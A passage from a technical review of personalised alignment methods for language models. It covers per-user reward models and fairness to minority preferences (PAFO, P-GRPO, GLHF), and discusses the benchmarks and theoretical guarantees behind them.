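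User 8 of Personal-LLM is the clearest test of whether personalisation protects a minority. The majority vote matched only 33% of this user's choices, and the ordinary reward model failed to capture the user's preferences. A dedicated model captured them well. P-RLHF had the best average accuracy but captured them only in part, so choosing a method by its average would have left this user worse off than with a dedicated model. P-RLHF shares most of its parameters between users, so training on the other seven probably shifted its predictions for User 8 towards their preferences.

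The dedicated model's success may not carry over to people. User 8 is a reward model, so its choices are perfectly consistent, and Dong and colleagues had tens of thousands of them. A person with unusual tastes who has had six conversations with a chatbot offers far less to learn from, and would have to rely on the shared designs that worked less well for user 8. *PAFO* compares P-RLHF, VPL and Group Preference Optimization on rare preferences like these.

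### The cost to safety and reasoning

A reward model that fits one person closely may lose what it learned from everyone else. Dong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a reward model separately for each user, starting from one that already performed well on safety and reasoning. They then evaluated the fine-tuned models on RewardBench. Models fine-tuned on P-SOUPS or Personal-LLM predicted their users' choices much better, but their safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. With TL;DR, both the predictions and the scores stayed about as accurate as before.

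Dong and colleagues call the loss a personalisation tax, but it could also come from further training on any narrow dataset, regardless of whose choices it records. Fine-tuning the same model on an equal amount of pooled data would separate the two explanations. The test covers only reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's responses could be larger or smaller. Dedicated models are also the design most prone to forgetting, because each is fine-tuned on only one user's data.

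If the loss is real, it may affect some users more than others. A model has to change most for people whose preferences differ most from the majority's, so those users could lose safety while gaining accuracy. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) similarly warns that a reward model trained only on one person's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences. Among other remedies, it suggests a shared safety model that filters or limits the personalised model's outputs. This would protect everyone equally only if the safety model were accurate for every group.

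### When shared features can be learned

Designs with shared features depend on training users whose choices reveal the right features. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out how varied those users have to be. The model is the one above, $r_u(x,y) = w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and the learner knows neither the features nor the weights. Kang measures the learner's mistakes by its regret, the welfare that users lose when it recommends a response $\hat y_u$ instead of their best response $y_u^*$:

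$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\big[r_u(x,y_u^*) - r_u(x,\hat y_u)\big].$$

Learning is efficient if total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. For a fixed dataset, it is efficient if the number of comparisons needed to bring regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about the same number of extra comparisons each time.

Suppose the learner has the right weights but its features are wrong by $g(x,y)$. The resulting error in user $u$'s score is $w_u\cdot g(x,y)$, and its average square over users and responses is

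$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)^\top G\, g(x,y)\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^\top\big].$$

Kang's diversity condition requires this quantity to stay above some positive minimum for every error that would change a recommendation enough to cause regret, so the users' weight vectors must span the directions that can change the best response. The condition holds if $G$ has full rank, meaning that for every direction in feature space, some users' weights have a component along it. Kang proves that, under the diversity condition, total regret is bounded for a simple learner that always fits all the data so far and favours the responses it currently scores highest. If the condition fails, the total regret of a broad class of learners after $T$ rounds grows at least in proportion to $\log T$.

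The second result is less secure than the first. Kang assumes throughout that the set of possible models is compact (roughly, bounded and including its limits) and that every user's best response beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. These assumptions seem to imply the diversity condition. An error that changes no user's scores cannot change any user's best response, and the margin excludes borderline cases. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets obtains the fast rate from these assumptions without requiring diversity separately. The $\log T$ result may therefore apply to a case that its assumptions rule out.

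Kang's simulation is inconclusive. With 10 users and 10 features, nearly all the regret came early in a run of 400,000 rounds, as the theorem predicts for diverse users, but Kang did not compare these users with ones who lacked diversity. The diagnostic Kang used to confirm diversity is also too weak, because it can be large when the weights vary a lot in one important direction and not at all in another.

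The condition is more useful for thinking about people who were not in the training data. Suppose the two relevant features are brevity and informality, and every rater who values one values the other equally. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two features, so the model cannot learn to separate them. This does not harm the raters, but the model will serve a new user badly if they want short, formal answers. Collecting more choices from that user would not help, because they can change only the user's weights on the features the model has already learned.

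### A trait that only a few people hold

A trait held by very few users can satisfy Kang's condition, because their contribution to $G$ only has to be positive, but the size of that contribution matters in practice. If half of all users give a feature a weight of 2 and the rest give it 0, the feature's entry in $G$ is 2. If only 1% of users give it a weight of 2, the entry is 0.04, 50 times smaller. Kang's limit on total regret grows at least with the inverse square of this entry, so it could be 2,500 times higher. That is a worst case, and real learning may be much faster, but 100 randomly chosen raters would still include only about one person with the trait.

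Regret is also an average over users. If the model has not learned a feature that matters to 1% of users, and this adds 0.5 to each one's regret per response, average regret rises by only 0.005. A developer could see average regret level off and conclude that the system had learned everyone's preferences, when the remaining failures had become hard to see in the average.

The obvious remedy is to oversample raters with the rare trait. This increases the feature's entry in $G$ during training, and a developer can still weight users by their true population shares when evaluating the model. Oversampling requires knowing in advance which traits matter. If the developer doesn't know, they can look for users whose choices remain hard to predict after many answers, then check whether those users are inconsistent or the features are inadequate.

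### Does personalisation beat a pooled model?

Kang suggests that the diversity condition explains why experimental results conflict. Many of the negative results come from Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They trained several personalised reward models, tested them on new users and compared them with an ordinary model trained on pooled data. The table shows how often the models ranked a new user's comparisons correctly.

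| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | Pooled model | Best personalised model | Other personalised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 100 | 73.7% | 87.0% | 65.3–82.6% |
| PRISM | 14.5 | 64.5% | 62.7% | 49.1–62.5% |
| Pref-LaMP | 49.2 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 43.6–67.3% |

In their main results for PRISM, Rezk and colleagues report a wider gap, with 77.9% accuracy for the pooled model and 52.8% to 74.3% for the personalised ones. Those figures use only one comparison from each of 139 new users, so the pooled model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The figures in the table are more reliable because they use all of the new users' test comparisons. There, the pooled model still beats the best personalised one, but by less than 2 points.

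Too little data about each user is a more plausible explanation for the result on PRISM than too little variety among users, which is unlikely because the participants came from 75 countries. Personalisation clearly helped on TL;DR, where users differed in a simple style preference and each new user supplied 100 comparisons. On Pref-LaMP, the task was to pick the title a researcher had written over the title of a similar paper. A model with no information about the researcher was right 85% of the time, so the task probably left little room for personal taste.

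The type of data may also explain why PReF did well in its own PRISM experiment and poorly here. PReF learns its features from several users' ratings of the same responses, but PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues added about 50 simulated ratings for each prompt, using a language model as the judge. Rezk and colleagues used the original ratings and had to modify PReF to score single responses. They attribute the wider conflict in the literature to published code that does not reproduce the reported results, missing comparisons with pooled models, and inconsistent choices of dataset.

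These averages don't show which users gained or lost. A personalised model could raise accuracy by 20 points for a tenth of PRISM's users and lower it by about 4 points for everyone else. Its average would be 1.8 points below the pooled model's, as the best personalised model's was, yet it might be fairer than the pooled model. A direct test would group the new users by how often the pooled model predicts their preferences correctly, then use separate comparisons to measure the change in accuracy for each group.

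### From better predictions to better responses

Rezk and colleagues also found that an accurate reward model need not produce a better chatbot. Training a separate policy for every user would be too expensive, so they used the scores to guide a shared language model as it wrote. At each step, the model chose the next token $v$ (a word or part of a word) with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

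where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the reward.

On Pref-LaMP, they scored the generated titles from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the researchers' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, LoRe and the pooled reward model both scored 46.0, although the pooled model was almost 20 points more accurate at ranking titles. The matching scores suggest that the rewards barely affected the text. The experiment may therefore be a better test of this way of using a reward model than of how well each model predicted its users' preferences.

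Showing the language model some of the user's past choices worked better. With the examples most relevant to the task, it scored 48.9, compared with 45.5 for a model with no information about the user. Dong and colleagues had found a similar method close to useless, but they used an older language model and asked it to predict choices rather than write text. Model size also matters, since examples gave little or no benefit with Rezk and colleagues' smallest model. For a developer with a capable language model, putting examples in the prompt is a simple baseline that any personalised reward model should have to beat.

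*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which general quality is less of a clue to which response a user would prefer. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user, along with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one response that met those criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters scored the responses for meeting the criteria, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those written to meet them and about 1.5 to the others, but both kinds scored above 4 for general quality. The best reward model chose the correct response 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. Models fine-tuned for personalisation did so between 49% and 68% of the time.

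These figures do not show that personalised reward models have reached a limit. Most of the models received no information about the user, so they could only predict what a typical person would prefer. They may have beaten chance partly because the rejected responses were also slightly worse in general quality, averaging 4.3 to 4.7 compared with 4.9 or more for the preferred ones. The benchmark has one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods such as VPL that learn from several questions per user. The general models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the strongest available.

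Their experiments with user histories are more informative. Adding a user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no history. Giving a reward model data about a person is evidently not enough if it was never trained to use that data.

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be for training a policy. It predicted this better than two earlier benchmarks, but its rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37 for two ways of using the rewards, and they came from six reward models. With so few models, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

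### Whose judgment counts

Most of these tests rely on simulated users or automated judges. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real conversations from 50 people and had human raters judge each stage of personalisation. Language models marked 40% to 60% of the facts about a user as relevant to a new prompt, while each rater marked only about 20%. Even when the models received only the facts that most raters had marked as relevant, the raters judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than generic ones.

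Several open models used as automated judges gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, but such mentions made almost no difference to human raters. High win rates from automated judges, including PReF's on PRISM, may therefore overstate the improvement users would notice.

Zhang, Liu and August also trained reward models to predict the human ratings, and the correlation reached only about 0.3. The raters' own judgments correlated with one another at only 0.325. If the models were predicting the average of three raters, a fourth rater would have achieved a correlation of roughly 0.44, so the models were closer to human performance than 0.3 alone suggests. The raters were also strangers to the people whose conversations they read, so a reward model that predicted a user's own reaction perfectly could still disagree with the raters' guesses about it.

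## Raising accuracy for rare preferences without lowering it for common ones

Zhao and colleagues found that personalised reward models are still less accurate for people with rare preferences. They propose Pareto Fairness Optimization (PAFO), which aims to raise accuracy for those people without lowering it for anyone else.

### Accuracy and the popularity of a preference

The finding comes from two datasets of simulated users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight responses each, all scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. Zhao and colleagues created 100 such users and gave each of them 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing, each between the user's favourite and least favourite of the eight responses.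 They treated the 15 users with the least support from the others as the minority.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the other dataset, DSP, in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in four styles (academic, business, entertainment and literary) and also kept an original answer in no special style. Zhao and colleagues assigned one favourite style to each of 500 simulated users: academic for 60%, business for 25%, and entertainment, literary and no special style for 5% each. Each user always prefers the answer in their favourite style to any other. Users with the three rare favourites formed the minority, again 15% of the total.

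The table shows how often each reward model ranked the test comparisons correctly. Regularisation and reweighting are meant to make P-RLHF fairer. Regularisation penalises differences between users' rewards, while reweighting gives each minority comparison a weight slightly above one.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
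| Ordinary (Bradley–Terry) | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Regularisation | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |
| Reweighting | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

Every model was more accurate for common preferences than for rare ones. On Personal-LLM, for every 10-point increase in the share of other users who held a preference, accuracy was about 8 points higher with the ordinary model, 5 with P-RLHF and 4 with PAFO.

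The ordinary model fails minority users on DSP because it has to rank the five styles in the same order for everybody. If that order follows popularity, a rare style loses to the academic and business styles and wins about half the time against the other two rare ones, so the model should be right about 25% of a minority user's comparisons. Its actual accuracy was 31%. VPL and Group Preference Optimization had nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary model for both groups, so they had probably learned almost nothing about individual users. P-RLHF clearly had learned something about them, but it was still 9 points less accurate for the minority on DSP and 19 points less accurate on Personal-LLM.

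Recommender systems show a similar pattern with real people. In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) divided 6,040 users of a film website into fifths by how closely their viewing resembled other people's. An ordinary recommender scored 0.24 for the least typical fifth and 0.45 for the most typical, on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. Some of that gap may come from having less data on the least typical users, because people who rate few films overlap less with everyone else. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, all users supplied the same number of comparisons, so the gap there must have another cause.

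### Why the pooled loss neglects rare preferences

A personalised reward model shares most of its parameters among all users but has some that are specific to each user. Suppose 100 users compare the same two responses, and 85 prefer response 1 while 15 prefer response 2. Let the model's score gap for user $u$ be $b + a_u$, where $b$ is shared and $a_u$ is specific to that user. Both $b$ and every $a_u$ start at zero.

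Training reduces the average Bradley–Terry loss by gradient descent. At the start, the gradient of each comparison's loss with respect to the score gap has size 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the first step therefore moves $b$ by 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.35 towards response 1, but moves each $a_u$ by only 0.5/100 = 0.005. The model now ranks response 1 first for everyone, which is right for the majority but wrong for the minority. The majority's gradients shrink as the model fits their choices, so the minority users' own parameters eventually outweigh $b$, but this takes about 300 steps.

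Practical optimisers even out the step sizes, so the delay in a real model could be much shorter. But Pan and colleagues observed a similar delay in their recommender, whose accuracy peaked for the most typical users after about 60 passes through the data and for the least typical after nearly 300. Zhao and colleagues trained for two passes on Personal-LLM and one on DSP, so some of the gap they found may be due to short training. A P-RLHF model trained for longer would have been a useful comparison.

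### How PAFO works

PAFO first trains models that specialise in each preference group, then combines what they have learned in a single model:

1. The developer trains a personalised reward model on everybody's comparisons. Because the majority dominates this model, it serves as the majority's specialist.
2. The developer copies this model and trains the copy further on a minority's comparisons alone, which produces that minority's specialist.
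3. For every training comparison, the specialist for that user's group calculates a margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.
4. A student model, which starts as a copy of a minority specialist, learns to reproduce these margins for all users.

The last step is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If $m_T$ is the specialist's margin and $m_S$ the student's, PAFO converts them into probabilities $q_T=\sigma(m_T)$ and $q_S=\sigma(m_S)$ and minimises

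$$\alpha L_{\mathrm{BT}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[q_T\log q_S + (1-q_T)\log(1-q_S)\big],$$

where $L_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the ordinary loss on the users' choices. The ordinary loss always rewards a larger margin. The distillation term rewards a match with the specialist, so if the specialist gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9, the student gains nothing from going higher.

In one example, a DSP user with literary tastes asks for three things needed for a successful job hunt. One answer is in rhyming verse and the other is a researcher's numbered list. P-RLHF scored the list 3.77 higher than the verse, implying a 2% chance that this user would choose the verse. PAFO scored the verse 0.66 higher, implying a 66% chance.

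The finished model does not require a group label, but it receives the user's ID and some of their past choices. On Personal-LLM, every test user had also supplied training data, so the model could have stored each user's group in the embedding for their ID. PAFO has not been tested on users with rare preferences who were absent from the training data.

### How much PAFO improves

PAFO had the highest minority accuracy on both datasets. It beat the ordinary reward model by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 on DSP, but P-RLHF alone beat that model by 14 and 38 points. Compared with P-RLHF, PAFO raised minority accuracy by 4.7 points and majority accuracy by 1.8 on Personal-LLM, and by 4.8 and 0.3 points on DSP. Its majority accuracy on DSP was only 0.04 points below the ordinary model's.

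PAFO's advantage over reweighting is smaller. On Personal-LLM, reweighting also improved on P-RLHF for both groups, and PAFO ranked only five more of the minority's 300 test comparisons correctly than reweighting did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On DSP, reweighting lowered majority accuracy by 2 points, or about 170 of 8,500 comparisons, while PAFO avoided that loss and was slightly more accurate for the minority.

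Zhao and colleagues tried only small weights, from 1.1 to 1.3. A weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight from 15% to just under 19%, but giving the two groups equal influence would require a weight of 5.7. They also chose the setting with the best majority accuracy among those that improved fairness. The results therefore do not show how much reweighting could help the minority, although larger weights might well reduce the majority's accuracy more.

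To find out which parts of PAFO matter, the researchers tested versions without some of them.

| Version | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF, the starting point | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67% | 74.47% | 82.73% | 49.41% |
| Majority's specialist teaches every pair | 71.33% | 90.29% | 69.60% | 78.85% |
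| Further fine-tuning instead of distillation | 73.67% | 89.53% | 67.40% | 77.84% |
| Full PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

Using the right specialist for each pair clearly helped on DSP, where neither simpler form of training improved minority accuracy. On Personal-LLM, further fine-tuning came within four comparisons of PAFO on minority accuracy. The overall pattern held when 10% or 20% of users counted as the minority, and PAFO still improved on P-RLHF for both groups.

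The minority specialist reached 86.67% accuracy, so these users are not inherently hard to predict. Their 300 training comparisons were enough to bring accuracy close to the majority's when training started from a general model. PAFO achieved only 29% of the specialist's gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP.

A simpler system would keep both models and use the specialist for minority users and P-RLHF for everyone else. Based on the figures in the table, its overall accuracy would be 88.9% on Personal-LLM and 79.0% on DSP, compared with 88.7% and 78.1% for PAFO. Its minority accuracy would be 12 and 8 points higher than PAFO's. Zhao and colleagues object that separate models take a lot of storage and that developers often do not know a user's group. Storage should be a minor problem, because each of their models adds only a small set of parameters to one shared language model. The objection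 about unknown groups is stronger, but it applies mainly to new users.

### What the theorem adds

Zhao and colleagues also argue that distillation moves the student in a direction that tends to benefit every group. They write the update as a weighted sum of the directions that would improve each group's utility, plus a covariance term. The weight for group $g$ is

$$\lambda_g=\mathbb{E}_g\left[\frac{\sigma(m_g)-\sigma(m_S)}{1-\sigma(m_S)}\right],$$

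where $m_g$ is the specialist's margin. The theorem requires these weights to be non-negative. To guarantee this, the proof assumes that the specialist gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the student does on every pair.

The specialist only has to be more confident than the student on average, but this must be the average in the formula, which gives extra weight to pairs that the student already predicts confidently. Suppose a group has two pairs. The specialist gives the chosen responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the student gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The specialist's plain average is higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, but the two terms in the formula are 0.8 and −3, so $\lambda_g$ is −1.1. The distillation term would then push against that group's utility. This can happen in practice because the student also trains directly on users' choices and may come to predict them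 better than the specialist does.

Non-negative weights would not guarantee much either. Ordinary pooled training also follows a weighted sum of the groups' directions, with positive weights equal to their shares of the data, yet it neglects the minority. The case for PAFO therefore rests on its experimental results.

### Simulated minorities and real people

The minorities in these experiments are preference groups, so the results do not show whether PAFO would narrow a gap between, say, religions.

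The preferences are also unusually consistent. A setting called the concentration parameter controls how the Personal-LLM users' weights are spread over the ten reward models. Zollo and colleagues found that users cluster very tightly around individual models at 0.01, and Zhao and colleagues set it even lower, at 0.001. At that value, a user's largest weight averages more than 0.99, so the 100 users are nearly copies of the ten reward models. The 15 minority users probably follow just one or two of them. On DSP, all users with the same favourite style follow the same rule. Both datasets therefore suit a method that trains specialists, because each group's members agree and never choose carelessly. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble people, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their results with human users.

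Some evidence from real people, however, suggests that accuracy does not depend strongly on how common a preference is. Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM, a language model that writes a description of a user's likely preferences before scoring responses, on participants in PRISM. They sorted the descriptions into clusters that contained between 18 and 930 comparisons. If accuracy were much lower for small clusters, counting every cluster equally would lower the average. But the average over clusters was 65.21%, almost the same as the 65.32% average over comparisons. The clusters' accuracies had a standard deviation of 4 points, about what sampling noise alone would produce.

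This does not rule out the problem that Zhao and colleagues describe. The clusters group people whose descriptions, written by the model, are similar, and people in a small cluster may still make the same choices as everyone else. To test the link directly, researchers would need many people to judge the same responses so they could measure how common each person's choices are, but PRISM's participants mostly judged responses to their own prompts.

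### Normalising rewards within groups during policy training

A fairer reward model helps users only if policy training preserves the improvement. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change that stage instead. Their method, P-GRPO, modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training a policy on rewards. In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response $i$ with reward $R_i$ receives an advantage

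$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that set of responses. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. P-GRPO replaces the two statistics with running figures for the user's preference group $p$:

$$\tilde A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

Suppose a group's rewards have averaged 0.3 so far, with a standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of 0.2, and four new responses earn 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54. GRPO gives the last response an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, although the rewards are nearly equal. P-GRPO gives the last response 1.2 and the others 1.0, so training reinforces all four. This avoids magnifying trivial differences, but it can also reinforce mediocre responses to an easy prompt. Subtracting a different average changes only the noise in an update,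 not its expected direction. Dividing by $\sigma_p$ has a more lasting effect because it changes how much each prompt and group counts.

Wang and colleagues say that GRPO favours the majority because it mixes the rewards of different groups. In their own formula, however, all the responses in a set answer the same prompt for the same user preference, so the majority's rewards never enter a minority's average. Their numerical example doesn't support this claim either. For groups whose responses succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, they calculate that GRPO's advantages have average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, but P-GRPO's formula gives the same three numbers.

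The method improved results in the paper's experiments. In one, an 8-billion-parameter language model had to pick the film a person watched next. The table shows its accuracy and the gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters of users. Stratified GRPO normalises within clusters but uses only the current batch of data.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
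| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |

P-GRPO's gain in accuracy over GRPO was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the evidence that it treats clusters more equally is weak. It reduced the gap between clusters by about one point, which is well within the variation between runs, judging by two methods that should be almost equivalent. Using one running average for all users gave a gap of 10.1 points, while assigning users to clusters at random gave 18.4. With 20 clusters the gap fell to 6.9 points, and with 50 it rose to 26.9, perhaps because some clusters had become very small.

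The clusters in this experiment are also demographic, since Wang and colleagues formed them from age, gender and occupation. In another test, on book reviews, the "groups" were star ratings, which the prompt already stated. Language-model judges preferred P-GRPO's reviews to GRPO's in 67% to 75% of comparisons. On a music task with clusters based on listening history, they preferred P-GRPO's text in 50% to 56%. In the main evaluation, P-GRPO won more often than it lost in every cluster, which suggests that gains for some groups did not worsen results for others, at least as measured by the judges' comparisons.

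*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps running statistics for each user instead of each group, and applies them only to the part of the reward that measures personal preference. This avoids defining groups, but the statistics will be unreliable for users with short histories. P-GRPO leaves any imbalance in the number of examples per group unchanged. *EQPO* (2025), a method for clinical reasoning, compensates for this imbalance by shrinking the advantages of large groups and enlarging those of small ones.

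Normalisation of this kind cannot correct a reward model that misjudges a minority's preferences. Subtracting a group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so if the model scores response 1 above response 2 for a user who prefers response 2, P-GRPO will still train the policy towards response 1. PAFO works on the ranking itself and could be applied before P-GRPO. No experiment has yet combined the two methods. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy on PAFO's scores, and Wang and colleagues used rewards based on correct answers and similarity to reference texts, not on a reward model learned from people's choices.

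## Guarantees for many overlapping groups at once

Most of the methods so far put each person in one group. But a 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to at least three, and a chatbot gives her one response. If older people tend to prefer one response and women another, training a separate policy for each group does not settle which one she should get. A developer could instead train a policy for every combination of groups, but $K$ groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations. With twenty groups, that is over a million, so most combinations would contain few raters or none.

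In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026), Brodkey, Tamez and Roth propose Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), a method that needs only one learner per group. It produces a single policy that depends on a user's group memberships. With enough data, it guarantees every group a fixed fraction of the welfare it could get from a policy chosen for that group alone. Gölz and colleagues had proved the same bound for Nash learning, but only for the population as a whole.

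### What each group can ask for

The idea comes from research on prediction. In *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, Blum and Lykouris (2019) argue that in areas such as medicine, groups care more about getting accurate predictions for themselves than about whether accuracy is equal across groups. They therefore look for a predictor that does nearly as well on each group as the best available rule for that group. Making predictions worse for one group to match another does not help meet this requirement, and no group has a reason to leave and set up its own service.

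When groups overlap, it can be impossible for one rule to do nearly as well on every group as the best rule for that group, even if all the groups have the same kind of goal. Blum and Lykouris prove this for groups that each want to minimise the average of their false positive and false negative rates. It happens because one person can affect one group's average more than another's. For example, a borrower who would repay a loan has more influence on the false negative rate of a group in which few people repay. The problem disappears if each group wants to minimise the average error over its members instead.

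GLHF applies this approach to comparisons between responses. Suppose a prompt has $m$ possible responses, and let a fixed policy be one that gives everybody the same distribution over them. For every group $g$ and every fixed policy $q$ within the KL limit, the learned policy $\pi$ should satisfy

$$P_g(q \succ \pi) - P_g(\pi \succ q) \le \varepsilon_g,$$

where $P_g(q \succ \pi)$ is the chance that a random member of $g$ prefers a response from $q$ to one from $\pi$. In other words, no fixed policy should beat the learned one by more than a small margin in any group. If the only group is the whole population, this is the goal of Nash learning.

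### How GLHF learns

Each group has a specialist, which consists of a distribution over the responses and a weight. All the specialists start with the reference model's distribution and equal weights. Training then takes one user at a time, and each user makes a single comparison:

1. The algorithm takes a weighted average of the specialists for the user's groups. This is the current policy for that user.
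2. The user compares two responses. The algorithm can pick the pair at random, or it can draw the first response from the current policy and the second at random from the rest.
3. The algorithm gives the chosen response a positive score and the rejected one a negative score, scaled so that the current policy's own average score is exactly zero.
4. Each specialist for the user's groups gains weight if its average score is positive and loses weight if it is negative. It also shifts its distribution towards the chosen response, within the KL limit. The other specialists do not change.

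The finished policy gives a new user the average of all the policies that the algorithm held for those memberships during training.

Suppose a user belongs to two groups, women and people over 45. The specialist for women gives response 1 in 90% of cases, the specialist for over-45s gives it in 50%, and the two have equal weight, so the current policy for this user gives response 1 in 70% of cases. If the user chooses response 2, it gets a score of 0.7 and response 1 gets −0.3. The average score is −0.2 for the specialist for women and 0.2 for the specialist for over-45s. With learning rates of 0.1, the first loses 2% of its weight and the second gains 2%. Both also move towards response 2, so their probabilities of giving response 1 fall to 89.1% and 47.5%.

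The specialists' gains and losses in weight cancel out, so their total weight stays nearly constant. If a specialist kept doing better than the policy within its group, its weight would grow exponentially and eventually exceed the total, which is impossible. The policy therefore performs about as well as each group's specialist within that group, and each specialist performs about as well as the best fixed policy for its group.

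This two-level structure comes from *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023). Blum and Lykouris's earlier algorithm needed a separate expert for every pairing of a group with a candidate rule, which is infeasible when the candidates are, for example, all possible linear models. Acharya and colleagues run one ordinary learning algorithm per group, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of groups. When they predicted medical costs this way, the combined predictions for some groups were more accurate than those of the group's best single linear model, because people in several groups benefited from several models.

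### How many comparisons a small group needs

Let $T$ be the total number of comparisons and $\eta_g$ the group's share of users. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the margin for every group is at most

$$\varepsilon_g = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{T\eta_g}} + \frac{8RH}{T\eta_g}.$$

Here $R$ is $m-1$ if the algorithm draws one response from the current policy, and $m(m-1)/2$ if it picks pairs at random. $H$ depends on the KL limit and the confidence level and grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

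The product $T\eta_g$ is the expected number of comparisons from the group itself. A group needs about the same number of its own comparisons whatever its size, so a group a quarter the size needs about four times as many comparisons in total. Suppose there are four responses and six groups, the KL limit is 0.5, and the developer wants 95% confidence that no fixed policy wins by more than 55% to 45%. With the more efficient way of choosing pairs, the formula gives a total of about 970,000 comparisons for a group with 20% of users and about 3.9 million for a group with 5%. Specifying 600 groups instead of 6 would only about double these totals, provided that the smallest group stayed the same size.

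### From winning comparisons to welfare

A policy can match or beat another in comparisons and still deliver less welfare, because comparisons don't fully reflect how much better one response is than another. In Gölz and colleagues' model of choice with inverse temperature $\kappa$, a response worth $d$ more to a user than another wins by an expected margin of $\tanh(\kappa d/2)$. At $\kappa = 4$, a tiny difference in welfare produces a margin of about 2 per unit of welfare, while a difference of 1, the largest possible, produces a margin of only 0.964. Small preferences can therefore count up to about 2.07 times as much as they should relative to large ones.

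That ratio limits each group's distortion. If $W_g^*$ is the group's average welfare under its own best fixed policy, GLHF guarantees

$$W_g(\pi) \ge \frac{W_g^*}{D(\kappa)} - \frac{2\varepsilon_g}{\kappa},$$

where $D(\kappa)$ is that ratio, the same factor as in the bound for Nash learning. At $\kappa = 4$ and with unlimited data, every group gets at least 48% of the welfare it could get from its own best fixed policy. Knowing users' memberships cannot improve this worst case, because the memberships might reveal nothing about preferences.

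The guarantee is much stronger when a group's members agree. If they all have the same favourite response, no member ever prefers another response to it. A policy that gave them anything worse would lose to the favourite more often than it won, and no other members could offset those losses. So a policy that nearly ties with the favourite must give the group nearly as much welfare, and distortion approaches 1. More generally, let $S_g$ be the average welfare that members would gain if each got their own favourite instead of the group's best fixed policy. Then

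$$W_g(\pi) \ge W_g^* - \big(D(\kappa)-1\big)S_g - \frac{2D(\kappa)\,\varepsilon_g}{\kappa}.$$

If the best fixed policy gives a group 0.90 and giving each member their own favourite would give 0.95, the loss at $\kappa = 4$ is at most about 0.05 and the distortion is at most 1.06. The shared favourite must also be available under the KL limit.

Preference groups therefore benefit most from GLHF. Demographic groups may benefit less, because most of the variation in preferences seems to lie within them. If 80% of men and 80% of women value only response 1 and the rest value only response 2, a policy that always gives response 1 has a distortion of 1 for both groups, but the other 20% of each group get nothing they value. The guarantee covers only groups the developer named.

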